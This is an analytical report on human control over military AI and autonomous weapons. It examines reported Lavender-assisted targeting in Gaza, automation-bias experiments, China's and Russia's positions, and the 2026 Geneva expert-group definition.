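Abraham's sources said that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen Lavender results by hand and found that 90 percent were right about the person's affiliation with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked somebody. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was confirming that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

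The army believed that the two military wings had no women, so a woman's voice meant that the software had probably made a mistake. But the check would not catch a man marked in error, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man.

The 10 percent error rate came from one sample, and lowering the cut-off would have let in weaker matches. The rate also measured only whether people belonged to Hamas, so it did not cover cases in which the software correctly identified a militant but the bomb killed someone else who was carrying his phone. Both points suggest that the error rate among targets who got only this check may have been higher than 10 percent, although later steps may have stopped some of the strikes.

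Kingsley reports that some officers made a slower check by tracing the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. At an hour each, checking 37,000 names would occupy 200 officers for a little over three weeks of eight-hour days, and Kingsley describes hundreds of intelligence officers looking for targets. An hour's check for everyone on the list would therefore have been slow but probably possible.

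### The limits on civilian harm

Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier Gaza wars, officers could sometimes risk killing five and only rarely ten or more. Abraham's sources put the early limit for a junior militant at 15 or 20 and said it dropped to five after a week and then rose again. Kingsley reports that the army tightened some of these rules from November and halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

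A limit of this kind is compatible with the law if a commander still weighs each strike below it. Abraham's sources said that nobody did this for junior militants, and that the same number applied whatever the man's rank or military importance. If they are right, a fixed number replaced the proportionality assessment.

The army's estimates of how many civilians were present were also crude. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels. Officers then typically assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as the rest of the neighbourhood. If phone use in a sector had fallen by 80 percent, officers would estimate that a house with 20 prewar residents now held four people, even if displaced relatives had raised the real number to 40. Power cuts could also make a crowded area look empty.

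The estimates also went out of date. Kingsley reports that in mid-November a strike aimed at a money changer killed two women. Officers had last checked his location seven hours earlier, and he had left by the time of the strike. Even a conscientious officer could therefore approve a strike based on a badly wrong estimate.

### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this. Their description of the process (IDF, 2024, last updated in October 2026) lists three human decisions. An intelligence analyst examines the basis for any suggestion from the software and identifies the target. An authorised intelligence officer approves it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the military advantage against the civilian harm expected from that attack. The IDF also say that analysts may not rely solely on either tool, and that Lavender is a database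 that organises existing intelligence about militants.

In an earlier reply to The Guardian, the IDF also denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. This denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained. In it, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He was talking about a 2021 operation and may have meant a different program from Lavender.

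At other times, the army has described its tools more boldly. In November 2023 it acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a New Yorker article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military said it used AI to select many targets in real time. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is mostly about what people did with the targets the tools produced.

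Kingsley's evidence on this point partly supports each side. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, which is close to the army's description. But at least eight officers said the amount of verification varied between units. Some units confirmed that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, a listing in Lavender was enough. The army replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

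Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, go further and call the reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The two explanations may be compatible, since a commander who accepts 90 percent confidence has little reason to give his officers more than a few seconds for each check.

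Abraham's sources also disagree about dates. The army reportedly approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks into the war, yet one officer remembered the mass bombing of junior militants as lasting only the first week or two. Another said that the whole list went into the tracking programs a few weeks later, as ground troops entered Gaza. It is therefore unclear how many people Israel attacked based on a 20-second check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully assess the reports unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

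There is good evidence that the written procedure required real judgment and that some units, at some times, exercised much less than it required. The evidence for a single army-wide practice is weaker. Concern about scrutiny also came from within the military. The Jerusalem Post describes a Washington Post report that senior Israeli officers debated whether AI recommendations were scrutinized enough.

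### Israel's argument in Geneva

At the GGE's September 2026 session, Israel argued against requiring human involvement throughout an autonomous weapon's operation. Its delegate said people can exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon, "without implying continuous human supervision". According to the automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Israel supported the chair's new phrase, "control and human judgment", because the old wording could lead readers to expect ongoing control.

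This resembles Britain's position, but Israel did not want the text to require the human judgment that Britain puts first. It objected to a clause under which people would determine, from the anticipated effects, that the attack would comply with the law. The clause might be read as requiring a human determination for each use, which Israel's delegate said the law does not require. He proposed that the text require only a lawful result. Israel also wanted the text to present limits on a weapon's use as examples of what states can do "where appropriate".

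Earlier in the session, in a discussion of which weapons the text should cover, Israel argued that who determines the target matters more than the exact moment of engagement. It said that once personnel have determined a specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human", according to the United Nations transcript.

Whether a person or the software determined the target is the right question to ask about Gaza, but a record of approval isn't enough to answer it. B. formally determined the target each time, but he says that the software did so and that he listened for a man's voice.

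The army defends its conduct in Gaza by citing an individual human assessment of every strike, while Israel's diplomats in Geneva say the law doesn't require a human determination for every use of an autonomous weapon. These positions are consistent, because an army can hold itself to more than the law requires and the Geneva text doesn't cover decision-support systems. But if the diplomats are right, the army could use autonomous weapons without a human determination for each use, as long as the attacks remained lawful.

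Gaza also gives Israel's argument some support. If Abraham's sources are right, the most important choices were made well before B. checked a target. Other people had decided who counted as a militant in the training data, whether 90 percent accuracy was good enough, and how many civilians the army would risk to kill a junior fighter. Better decisions at that stage might have protected more people than giving B. another 20 seconds. But early decisions can be just as careless as the final approval, and harder for the approving officer to correct. Officers reportedly lowered the cut-off because they were short of targets, and a bad cut-off affects thousands of cases at once.

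### Do soldiers defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the usual explanation for why a human check turns into a formality. It can cause errors of omission, where people fail to act because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission, where they act on its bad advice. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example. They write that the American warship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification.

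Their own experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was correct.

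The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases and the public in 11.6 percent. The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, but a similar ratio. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a machine. Defense One (2026) reports that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the algorithm.

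Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They were right 77 percent of the time in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

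Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran a larger study with people closer to the real job. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, they built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the expected civilian harm was high. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and that more detailed information closed the gap between the two sources. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations of the software's advice.

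This is strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers naturally trust a machine more than a person. It is weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's mistakes, because a soldier can trust software less than a colleague and still approve too many targets from both. Shereshevsky himself warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

Research outside the military suggests the same. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) cites nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their normal work. Where experts did realistic tasks, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that a major cause of the bias may be that participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

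### Deference by order

The officers in Abraham's account had an incentive not to review the AI's output. B. remembered his superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." Five officers told Kingsley that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day.

The officers also knew that the system made errors, and B. knew it was only 90 percent accurate. According to the sources, the army had told officers to treat the software's output essentially as an order because the mistakes were statistically acceptable. Automation bias, as psychologists use the term, describes this poorly. Kahn and colleagues attribute the problem to human error unless standard procedures instruct operators to follow the software without critical thinking, and Abraham's sources describe that exception. A January 2026 essay in War on the Rocks similarly argues that doctrine and command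 climate determine whether officers treat judgment as a duty or as friction.

The experiments and the testimony can therefore both be right. Soldiers may be wary of software when they are free to decide for themselves, yet still approve its targets in seconds when their superiors want speed. The cadets also had to identify each aircraft before they saw any advice, whereas B. saw the machine's answer first.

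People can come to check a system's output less carefully once they are used to it being right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. B. said the checks shrank because Lavender was "getting it right" most of the time.

To review a proposed target properly, an officer needs time, access to the underlying intelligence and permission to reject the target without having to find a replacement. Training against automation bias will do little if he has 20 seconds per target and a quota to meet. A rough test of the review is to compare how often officers reject targets with how often the software is known to be wrong. If 10 percent of its proposals are wrong and officers reject only 1 percent, they are missing at least nine in every ten mistakes.

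### Volume and junior officers

Software that proposes many more targets would change how an army fights, even if every target were lawful. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back because they could not find or process every target they were allowed to hit. Shereshevsky, who developed this argument with Yuval Shany, compares a human process that identifies 100 targets in a year with software that produces 50 in a day. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest presuming a strike unlawful if the software helped select the target and the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this might encourage the defender to hide more of its forces among civilians.

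Limits on civilian risk can also become quotas. Kingsley reports that on 8 October 2023 the Israeli high command allowed strikes that would together endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Military officials called this a precautionary cap, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might treat it as a quota. When the command removed the limit two days later, it also removed a requirement to count the daily total.

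The number of targets created the same pressure in the 2026 war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets, and struck thousands of targets in a short time. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven reportedly brought senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". It also describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. If the output was the same, each person handled 100 times as much. In the quoted statement, Cooper does not say how long people have to decide or how often they reject a target.

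Mission command seems to offer a way to cope with the number of decisions, by spreading them among more junior officers. In Gaza the army gave mid-ranking officers the authority to approve most strikes. They needed senior permission only for targets near sensitive sites such as schools, or to exceed the limits.

When the number of attacks fell, one of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 new targets to the tracking system "totally of my own accord". This made sense to him then, but in retrospect it seemed a serious decision to have made alone. In a way he showed the initiative the doctrine asks for, because he understood that his superiors wanted more strikes and acted without waiting for orders.

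Commanders usually delegate a decision because a subordinate, such as a lieutenant at a river crossing, can see things that headquarters cannot. That reason was missing here, because an intelligence officer looking at a database entry at a base in Israel knows little that his superiors couldn't also look up. Moving the decision down to him adds speed but no local knowledge. Delegation also divides responsibility for the strikes as a whole, since each officer sees his own and nobody has to approve the total.

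Delegation worked better in units where officers used their freedom to be stricter than the minimum, insisting on hearing a man speak about his role in Hamas before they confirmed him as a target. This suggests delegating the power to refuse targets more widely than the power to approve them. Under such a rule, any analyst could remove a name from the list, but only a senior officer could lower the cut-off, raise the limit on civilian deaths or add a thousand people at once. The campaign would move more slowly, as in earlier wars when officers had to build the case against each person individually.

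## China and Russia: narrow definitions and centralised command

China and Russia both say that humans must keep control of autonomous weapons, but neither wants other states to define that control. China says it would accept a treaty banning one class of these weapons, but defines the class so narrowly that few weapons are likely to belong to it. Russia, like Israel, argues that existing law is enough, and it opposes any new restriction. Both armies also have a reputation for centralised command, and some Western analysts expect such armies to trust machines more readily than junior officers.

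Most public evidence on China and Russia consists of diplomats' statements. There is less on doctrine and much less on what units do, so promises made in Geneva are weak evidence of how either country's forces behave in combat.

### Five features at once

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

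- It carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes in its task or controls it from beginning to end.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the scenario or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposes banning only weapons that have all five characteristics, so a weapon that lacks even one would be allowed. For example, the ban would not cover a drone whose software stays the same after launch, even if the drone targets people by their body heat, attacks soldiers and civilians alike, and cannot be recalled. An engineer could also exempt a weapon from the ban by adding an off switch.

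The list is open-ended, as the characteristics in the paper "include but [are] not limited to" these five. If a weapon also had to have a sixth, the class would be even smaller. China also asks for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so it isn't settled how much a weapon would have to learn to fall within the class.

The fourth feature creates a different problem. The law of war already forbids weapons that by nature strike soldiers and civilians alike, so every weapon in China's banned class is already unlawful. A treaty could still help, because states would no longer have to argue over each case. China's model is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before such lasers had spread and which bans both their use and their transfer. The protocol is a respectable precedent for acting early, but it outlawed something that many lawyers had thought was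 legal, whereas China's proposal would mostly repeat an existing prohibition.

A study quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes the threshold as extremely high, but the Chinese delegates its researchers interviewed didn't see the definition as narrow. They thought weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If they are right, the second feature may become common. It is harder to see why any army would want the fourth, since a weapon that attacks regardless of the target would also attack its owner's troops.

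### The weapons in between

Under the 2022 paper, an acceptable weapon may have a high degree of autonomy but is "always under human control". People can use it reliably and suspend it at any time, and it complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

The acceptable and unacceptable classes don't cover all lethal weapons. Each of the other four features can be present or absent, which gives sixteen combinations. One of them is unacceptable. An acceptable weapon must be under control, stoppable and able to discriminate, which rules out three of the features and leaves only learning open. At most two combinations are therefore acceptable, and at least thirteen are in neither class.

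Some of the thirteen are nearly contradictory, such as a weapon that nobody controls at any stage but somebody can stop. Others are ordinary. For example, a missile that attacks only warships in an area an officer has chosen isn't unacceptable, because it discriminates, but it isn't acceptable either if nobody can recall it after launch.

China's standard for acceptable weapons is surprisingly strict on paper because it requires a power to suspend them "at any time". The American directive lets officials approve weapons that nobody can override after activation, which China's standard would exclude. However, China leaves enforcement to each government. Countries should "decide on their own specific measures" according to their national situation, and may share experience through case studies and workshops. The paper also recommends self-restraint in research, training for developers and users,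 and human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, and suggests that states write ethical norms first.

China has a reasonable point about where autonomy matters. A reconnaissance drone may fly itself for days without raising humanitarian concerns, because its autonomy plays no part in killing. In its paper, China therefore asks negotiators to distinguish attacks on people from attacks on equipment, and offensive weapons from defensive ones. These distinctions would support the kind of tiered rules that Mako and Al-Thani recommend to Washington, but the five-feature test uses none of them.

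### China's position in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China supports negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". That December, China abstained on the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. China therefore sounds more favourable to a treaty than the United States or Russia, but has not committed to a date.

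China was more specific in the expert group in 2026. On 31 August, according to the United Nations transcript, it asked for a definition that covered only weapons "designed to be used to kill people" and capable of doing so. A munition that targets radars would presumably fall outside the definition, even if it usually kills the crew. A munition that targets tanks would be an arguable case, because its maker could say it was designed to destroy vehicles. Switzerland's delegate warned that "designed to" would draw attention away from what a system can do and towards its stated purpose, which the owner chooses.

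China also wanted to delete a sentence saying that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human has programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets. It feared that the sentence would make the definition cover missiles. But without it, a state could argue that a weapon was not autonomous because someone had already intervened by entering "armoured vehicles" into the software. The chair strongly cautioned against the deletion.

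When the group discussed the human role the next day, China said that judgment is "embedded" in human control, according to the United Nations transcript, and supported returning to the older wording, "human judgment and control". It then objected to much of the text that would have made the phrase more specific. The draft mentioned limits on the types of targets and on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and China wanted to keep only the limits on targets. It argued that distinction and precaution make a use lawful, and that the ways of meeting them differ from battle to battle. It also called legal obligations "internal affairs" for which there can be no uniform standard, and proposed cutting a passage that apparently included a human assessment of those obligations.

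Another clause barred a weapon from substantially changing its mission parameters unless a human made or authorised the change. China thought this could lead to constant human control and seemed to want people to be able to authorise such changes in advance. The exact meaning is uncertain because the transcript was automatically generated from an interpreter's words. If this reading is right, China was asking for weapons to have more autonomy than the French ethics committee would allow.

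China later proposed that developers build in "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed. This drops the most demanding part of its 2022 paper, which said that humans must be able to suspend every acceptable weapon at any time. The newer wording is probably closer to what engineers can deliver, and it would make missiles that cannot be recalled after launch acceptable again.

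The group adopted its report on 4 September, and China welcomed it about a week later at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. In a short statement there, China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for further work. In November the conference gave the experts two more years to elaborate an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. Jurist names the United States and Russia among the powers that prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and gives no position for China. Since the convention works by consensus, China must at least have chosen not to block the compromise, but that doesn't show whether it thinks the conditions for a treaty are now mature.

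### Russia's definition

In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a fully autonomous unmanned technical means, other than ordnance, that carries out its missions without any operator involvement. Russia (2018) had already taken this approach when it gave the expert group a working definition from its defence ministry that began with unmanned equipment.

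The exclusion of ordnance (bombs, missiles and other munitions) matters most. Read literally, the definition would cover a robotic tank that picks its own targets and fires shells at them, but not a loitering munition, a drone that picks its own target and dives into it. Much of the debate in Geneva is about weapons like the drone.

The requirement that no operator be involved narrows the definition further. Somebody usually chooses the area and the type of target before launch. If that counts as involvement, as it well might, a weapon could search for hours and strike whatever it found, yet not count as autonomous. The threshold would then be about as high as in the old British and French definitions.

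Russia was more accommodating on this in 2026 than its own definition suggests. On 31 August it insisted that the group's text cover weapons whose parts are distributed, such as those with sensors in one vehicle, command software in another and the missile in a third. This would close a loophole. But Russia also wanted to add "causing death to a person" after "engage a target", because it thought the group had no mandate to discuss damage to infrastructure. Taken literally, this wording would classify a weapon by its results. The same munition would be a lethal autonomous weapon if it hit an occupied tank, but not if the crew had already fled. The American proposal for the same place in the text, "with lethal force", avoids this problem because it describes the force the weapon applies, whether or not anyone dies.

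### Control as each state sees fit

Russia has accepted human control in principle for years. In a 2021 paper for the expert group, it said that people must keep control over autonomous weapons no matter how advanced they become. The disagreement is about who decides what control means. Russia holds that each state should choose the specific forms and methods, and that these can include means other than direct control.

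Russia's 2025 submission lists several means of human oversight. Some also appear in the American and British positions, including limits on target types, duration, area and scale; realistic testing; trained operators; and timely intervention and deactivation. Others are much less directly related to an attack, such as making the system more reliable and controlling the production of its parts and its eventual disposal. These measures are sensible for any weapon, but they do not stop an operator from attacking the wrong village. The list has no minimum, so a government could choose only the least demanding measures.

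Russia says in its submission that a weapon's control system should allow a human operator "or the upper-level control system" to intervene and change how the weapon works or switch it off. The wording does not require a person to run the upper-level system, so a headquarters computer that redirects a swarm might satisfy a requirement that appears under the heading of human control. Pakistan's delegate raised a similar worry in September about the chair's phrase "control and human judgment".

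Elsewhere in the same document, Russia goes further and lists continuous monitoring by an operator who can end a mission in an emergency as one way to reduce risk. This is stricter than Norway's proposal in Geneva, which did not call for constant control, but Russia says only that states "could" use such measures.

Russia is clearer about responsibility. The official who assigns the weapon a mission and orders its use is responsible, and needs adequate knowledge of how it works. States, developers and manufacturers are responsible for their own decisions. This resembles Miller's idea of control as what a commander needs in order to answer for a weapon, but Miller would also require the design to let commanders understand and restrict it. Beyond naming who is responsible, Russia leaves nearly everything to the official's government.

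National discretion leaves no way to say that a state has chosen badly, though there are arguments for the Russian view. Armies differ, a rule about live video links would favour countries with good satellites, and existing law usually leaves states to choose how they comply. In a June working paper on military AI, Russia (2026) rejects talk of "responsible" use because nobody can say who would judge it or by what criteria. China objected to the word in September for the same reason, though it offered to be flexible. Both states are right that the term has this weakness, but if no outsider may judge a state's use of a weapon, the claim that humans control it is equally hard to judge.

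The June paper also says that reliability, explainability and traceability should not be brought into the discussion, because they are subjective and not legal concepts. A few pages later, it lists greater reliability as a method of human control. These passages are consistent only if Russia accepts reliability as an aim for its own engineers but objects to other states applying it as a standard.

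### Opposition to new rules

Russia opposes restrictions on military AI, arguing that the law of war already applies in full and addresses people, not machines, so the remedy is for states to comply with it in good faith. It says AI can help armies comply by improving accuracy and reducing human error. It also says that discussing bans is premature until states agree on how to define basic terms, including "AI".

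Events in September offer a test of that last argument. The expert group agreed on a characterisation of these weapons, and Russia joined the consensus. About a week later, at the preparatory meeting, Russia said that its position on regulation was unchanged and that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions or prohibitions, according to the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The group's characterisation is only a working one, so Russia can say that the definition is still unfinished, but agreement on terms seems unlikely to change its mind.

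Russia also cares a great deal about where states discuss the subject. It voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) said that the 2024 resolution pursued an unacceptable goal. Russia calls the summits on responsible military AI "destructive", on the grounds that a limited group of countries writes standards there and may later press other states to adopt them. It wants the work to stay in the CCW, where the consensus rule lets any state block a result. In November it raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law is enough.

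### Human control in Ukraine

Russia's drone war shows that a rule requiring human control achieves little by itself. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes small attack drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the pilot can see the target and call off the attack until the last moment. These weapons meet nearly every standard of human control that states have proposed, but according to Mako, Russian crews have used them to hunt civilians deliberately, in what people have called a "human safari".

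Mako reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and that civilian casualties from them rose by 120 percent in a year. He concludes that Russia's semi-autonomous and AI-enhanced systems are more likely to weaken compliance with the law than to strengthen it. The figures don't quite support this, because they cover short-range drones in general, many of which a person steers all the way to the target, and because the number of drones in the war has grown greatly. They are good evidence against Russia's assurance that human oversight and existing law are sufficient, but they show little about whether autonomy improves or worsens compliance.

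Russia also uses weapons with far less human involvement. In a report for CSIS, Bondar (2026) finds that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat and keeps developing it despite civilian casualties. Bondar cites Ukrainian technical analysis of intercepted V2U attack drones. Ukraine has an interest in this conclusion, and examining a drone's hardware reveals more about what it can do than about what its crew told it to do on a given day. Mako, writing in the same month, says that a human commander still makes the final decision to engage. Both may be right if they are describing different weapons.

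If Bondar is right, Russia could use its own definition to deny that the V2U is a lethal autonomous weapon. The V2U attacks by crashing into its target, so Russia could call it ordnance. Russia could make the same argument about the drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026.

### Party committees and political officers

China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party, and their command system exists partly to keep them loyal to the Party. In larger units, a commander shares authority with a political commissar of equal standing, and both sit on a Party committee that makes important decisions collectively. In an emergency the commander may act alone, but must then report to the committee and accept its review. Smaller units also have political officers. Xi Jinping has also stressed the personal authority of the chairman of the Central Military Commission, a post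 he holds.

Specialists disagree about how much this slows an army down. Two leaders and a committee can delay a decision, and an officer who expects a political review may prefer to wait for orders. But the committee can also settle the plan beforehand and leave the fighting to the commander, while the commissar deals with morale, discipline and personnel. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so outsiders have to judge the present system from regulations, exercises and what Chinese officers write about themselves.

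For about a decade, Chinese military newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Mission command requires almost exactly these abilities. Chinese authors also discuss a method usually translated as "entrusted command", in which the superior assigns the task and the subordinate works out how to do it. The Chinese forces therefore know the idea and see why they might need it, but it is much less certain how far a battalion commander can use it with a commissar beside him and a headquarters able to reach him by video.

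### Russian command

Russia has a tradition of one-man command, under which a single officer decides and answers for the unit. Unlike in China, no committee shares command. Russia revived a political directorate in 2018, but its officers advise and indoctrinate, and commanders do not need their agreement to issue orders. Centralisation comes mainly from planning. Higher headquarters work out the operation in detail, and tactical units carry out practised drills.

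Russian regulations, like Soviet ones before them, praise initiative, but there initiative generally means finding a way to carry out the order despite obstacles. An American officer showing disciplined initiative may depart from the order itself if it no longer serves the commander's intent.

The first weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine exposed the weaknesses of Russia's centralised command. Many units learned their mission only shortly before crossing the border, and junior officers had little basis for improvising when the plan failed. Senior officers went forward to sort out the confusion, and several generals died there. Russian forces now often attack in very small groups, which a commander may watch through a drone and direct by radio, almost man by man. This is tighter control than the Soviet army could have managed. But drone units have also improvised equipment and tactics at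 the front without waiting for Moscow. There is no good public measure of whether tighter control or local improvisation is the stronger trend.

Russian military writers give AI a role that suits the older tradition of centralised command. They distinguish plain automation from "intellectualisation", which adds machine learning, and they value AI for analysing large amounts of data and for creating and issuing commands automatically under time pressure. These uses mostly improve the work of headquarters and don't require letting munitions interpret their orders.

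### Would a centralised army trust machines more?

A general who doubts his lieutenants' judgment may prefer a machine, because he can give it exact limits and it will not desert or argue. The "five incapables" suggest that China's leaders do have such doubts. Russia came close to making this argument in its 2025 submission, where it said that AI weapons can reduce the harm caused by an operator's errors, his mental or physical state, and his "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". Russia may have had hatred or fanaticism in mind, but the submission makes no exception for a soldier who refuses on moral grounds to fire on a village.

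However, the argument conflates two military uses of AI. Software that recommends targets or drafts orders at headquarters strengthens senior commanders, so a centralised army has good reason to want it. A munition that chooses targets after losing its communications link takes that decision away from them. Generals who dislike leaving the decision to a lieutenant may also dislike leaving it to a machine, because they cannot monitor or correct either in time.

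Political control gives China a further reason for caution. A committee can ask a commander why he acted, but it can usually learn much less from a munition, especially one destroyed in the attack. Programmers may be disloyal, and an enemy may tamper with software or data, so the Party would have to supervise engineers as closely as it supervises officers. Autonomous munitions also wouldn't resolve the Party's distrust of people at the top of the hierarchy, where it expelled two former defence ministers in 2024.

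Comparison with other armies also counts against the claim. The United States teaches mission command and has a policy that permits autonomous weapons. Israel's army prides itself on the initiative of its junior officers, yet according to Abraham's sources some of them deferred to a program on instructions from their superiors. In Ukraine, jamming explains Russian choices at least as well as command culture does. To deal with lost radio links, Russia has apparently adopted both fibre-optic cables, which keep a human connected, and autonomous seekers, which work without one.

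The psychological experiments can't settle the matter, because their military participants were American cadets and Israeli personnel. China's diplomatic statements don't settle it either. In its 2022 paper, China insists on weapons that people can always suspend, but its objections of September 2026 would allow machines to act for longer and over wider areas. Diplomats may resist a limit just to keep an option open, without any plan to use it.

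Neither the Chinese nor the Russian army publishes whether its munitions carry on, return or shut themselves down when the communications link fails. That setting would be more informative, because it would show how far commanders trust the weapons to operate alone. China's delegate gave one hint in September, when arguing against a stricter rule on deactivation, by saying that some small autonomous weapons switch themselves off once they are disconnected.

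## The Geneva text of 2026: one wording for 128 states

On 4 September 2026 the expert group in Geneva adopted a report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, with the first common definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so the United States, Russia, China or Israel could each have blocked the report. It also calls for "control and human judgment" over these weapons, a phrase that governments were interpreting differently before they adopted it.

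The report isn't a treaty. The group's 2023 mandate was to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states had not decided whether the instrument would be binding.

### From guiding principles to a draft

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the parties agreed to hold an informal expert meeting. By 2019 the formal group that followed had agreed on eleven guiding principles. They confirm that IHL applies in full and that people remain responsible, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also call for a responsible chain of human command and control, and for states to check whether new weapons are lawful.

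Another principle is that states should not anthropomorphise the technology when they make policy. This makes it harder to justify a rule based on the likeness between a munition and a lieutenant, and some of the Australian proposals come close to such a rule.

The principles described the human role only loosely. Human-machine interaction could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, depending on the operational context and what the weapon can do. Diplomats spent the next seven years trying to define the role more specifically.

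Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he kept revising as positions shifted. He later told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years. A list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows a new version on 5 June 2026, a draft report on 7 July, further suggestions from the chair, and a revised report on 3 September. The clause on measures of control was paragraph 38 on the Tuesday of the final week, paragraph 37 on the Thursday and paragraph 36 in the end.

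### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an essay on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. He considers the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the definition only a mixed success.

The definition starts with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that the weapon needs them to work. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon system under the earlier wording.

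In den Bosch told delegates that the new wording means the same as the old and avoids terms they understood differently. Sari doubts this. Engineers design a launcher to fire a particular missile, but the parts of a modern network can be connected much more loosely. One drone may spot a vehicle, another sensor may confirm it, and any of several munitions may strike it, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. These parts operate together, but nobody can say in advance exactly which of them make up the weapon.

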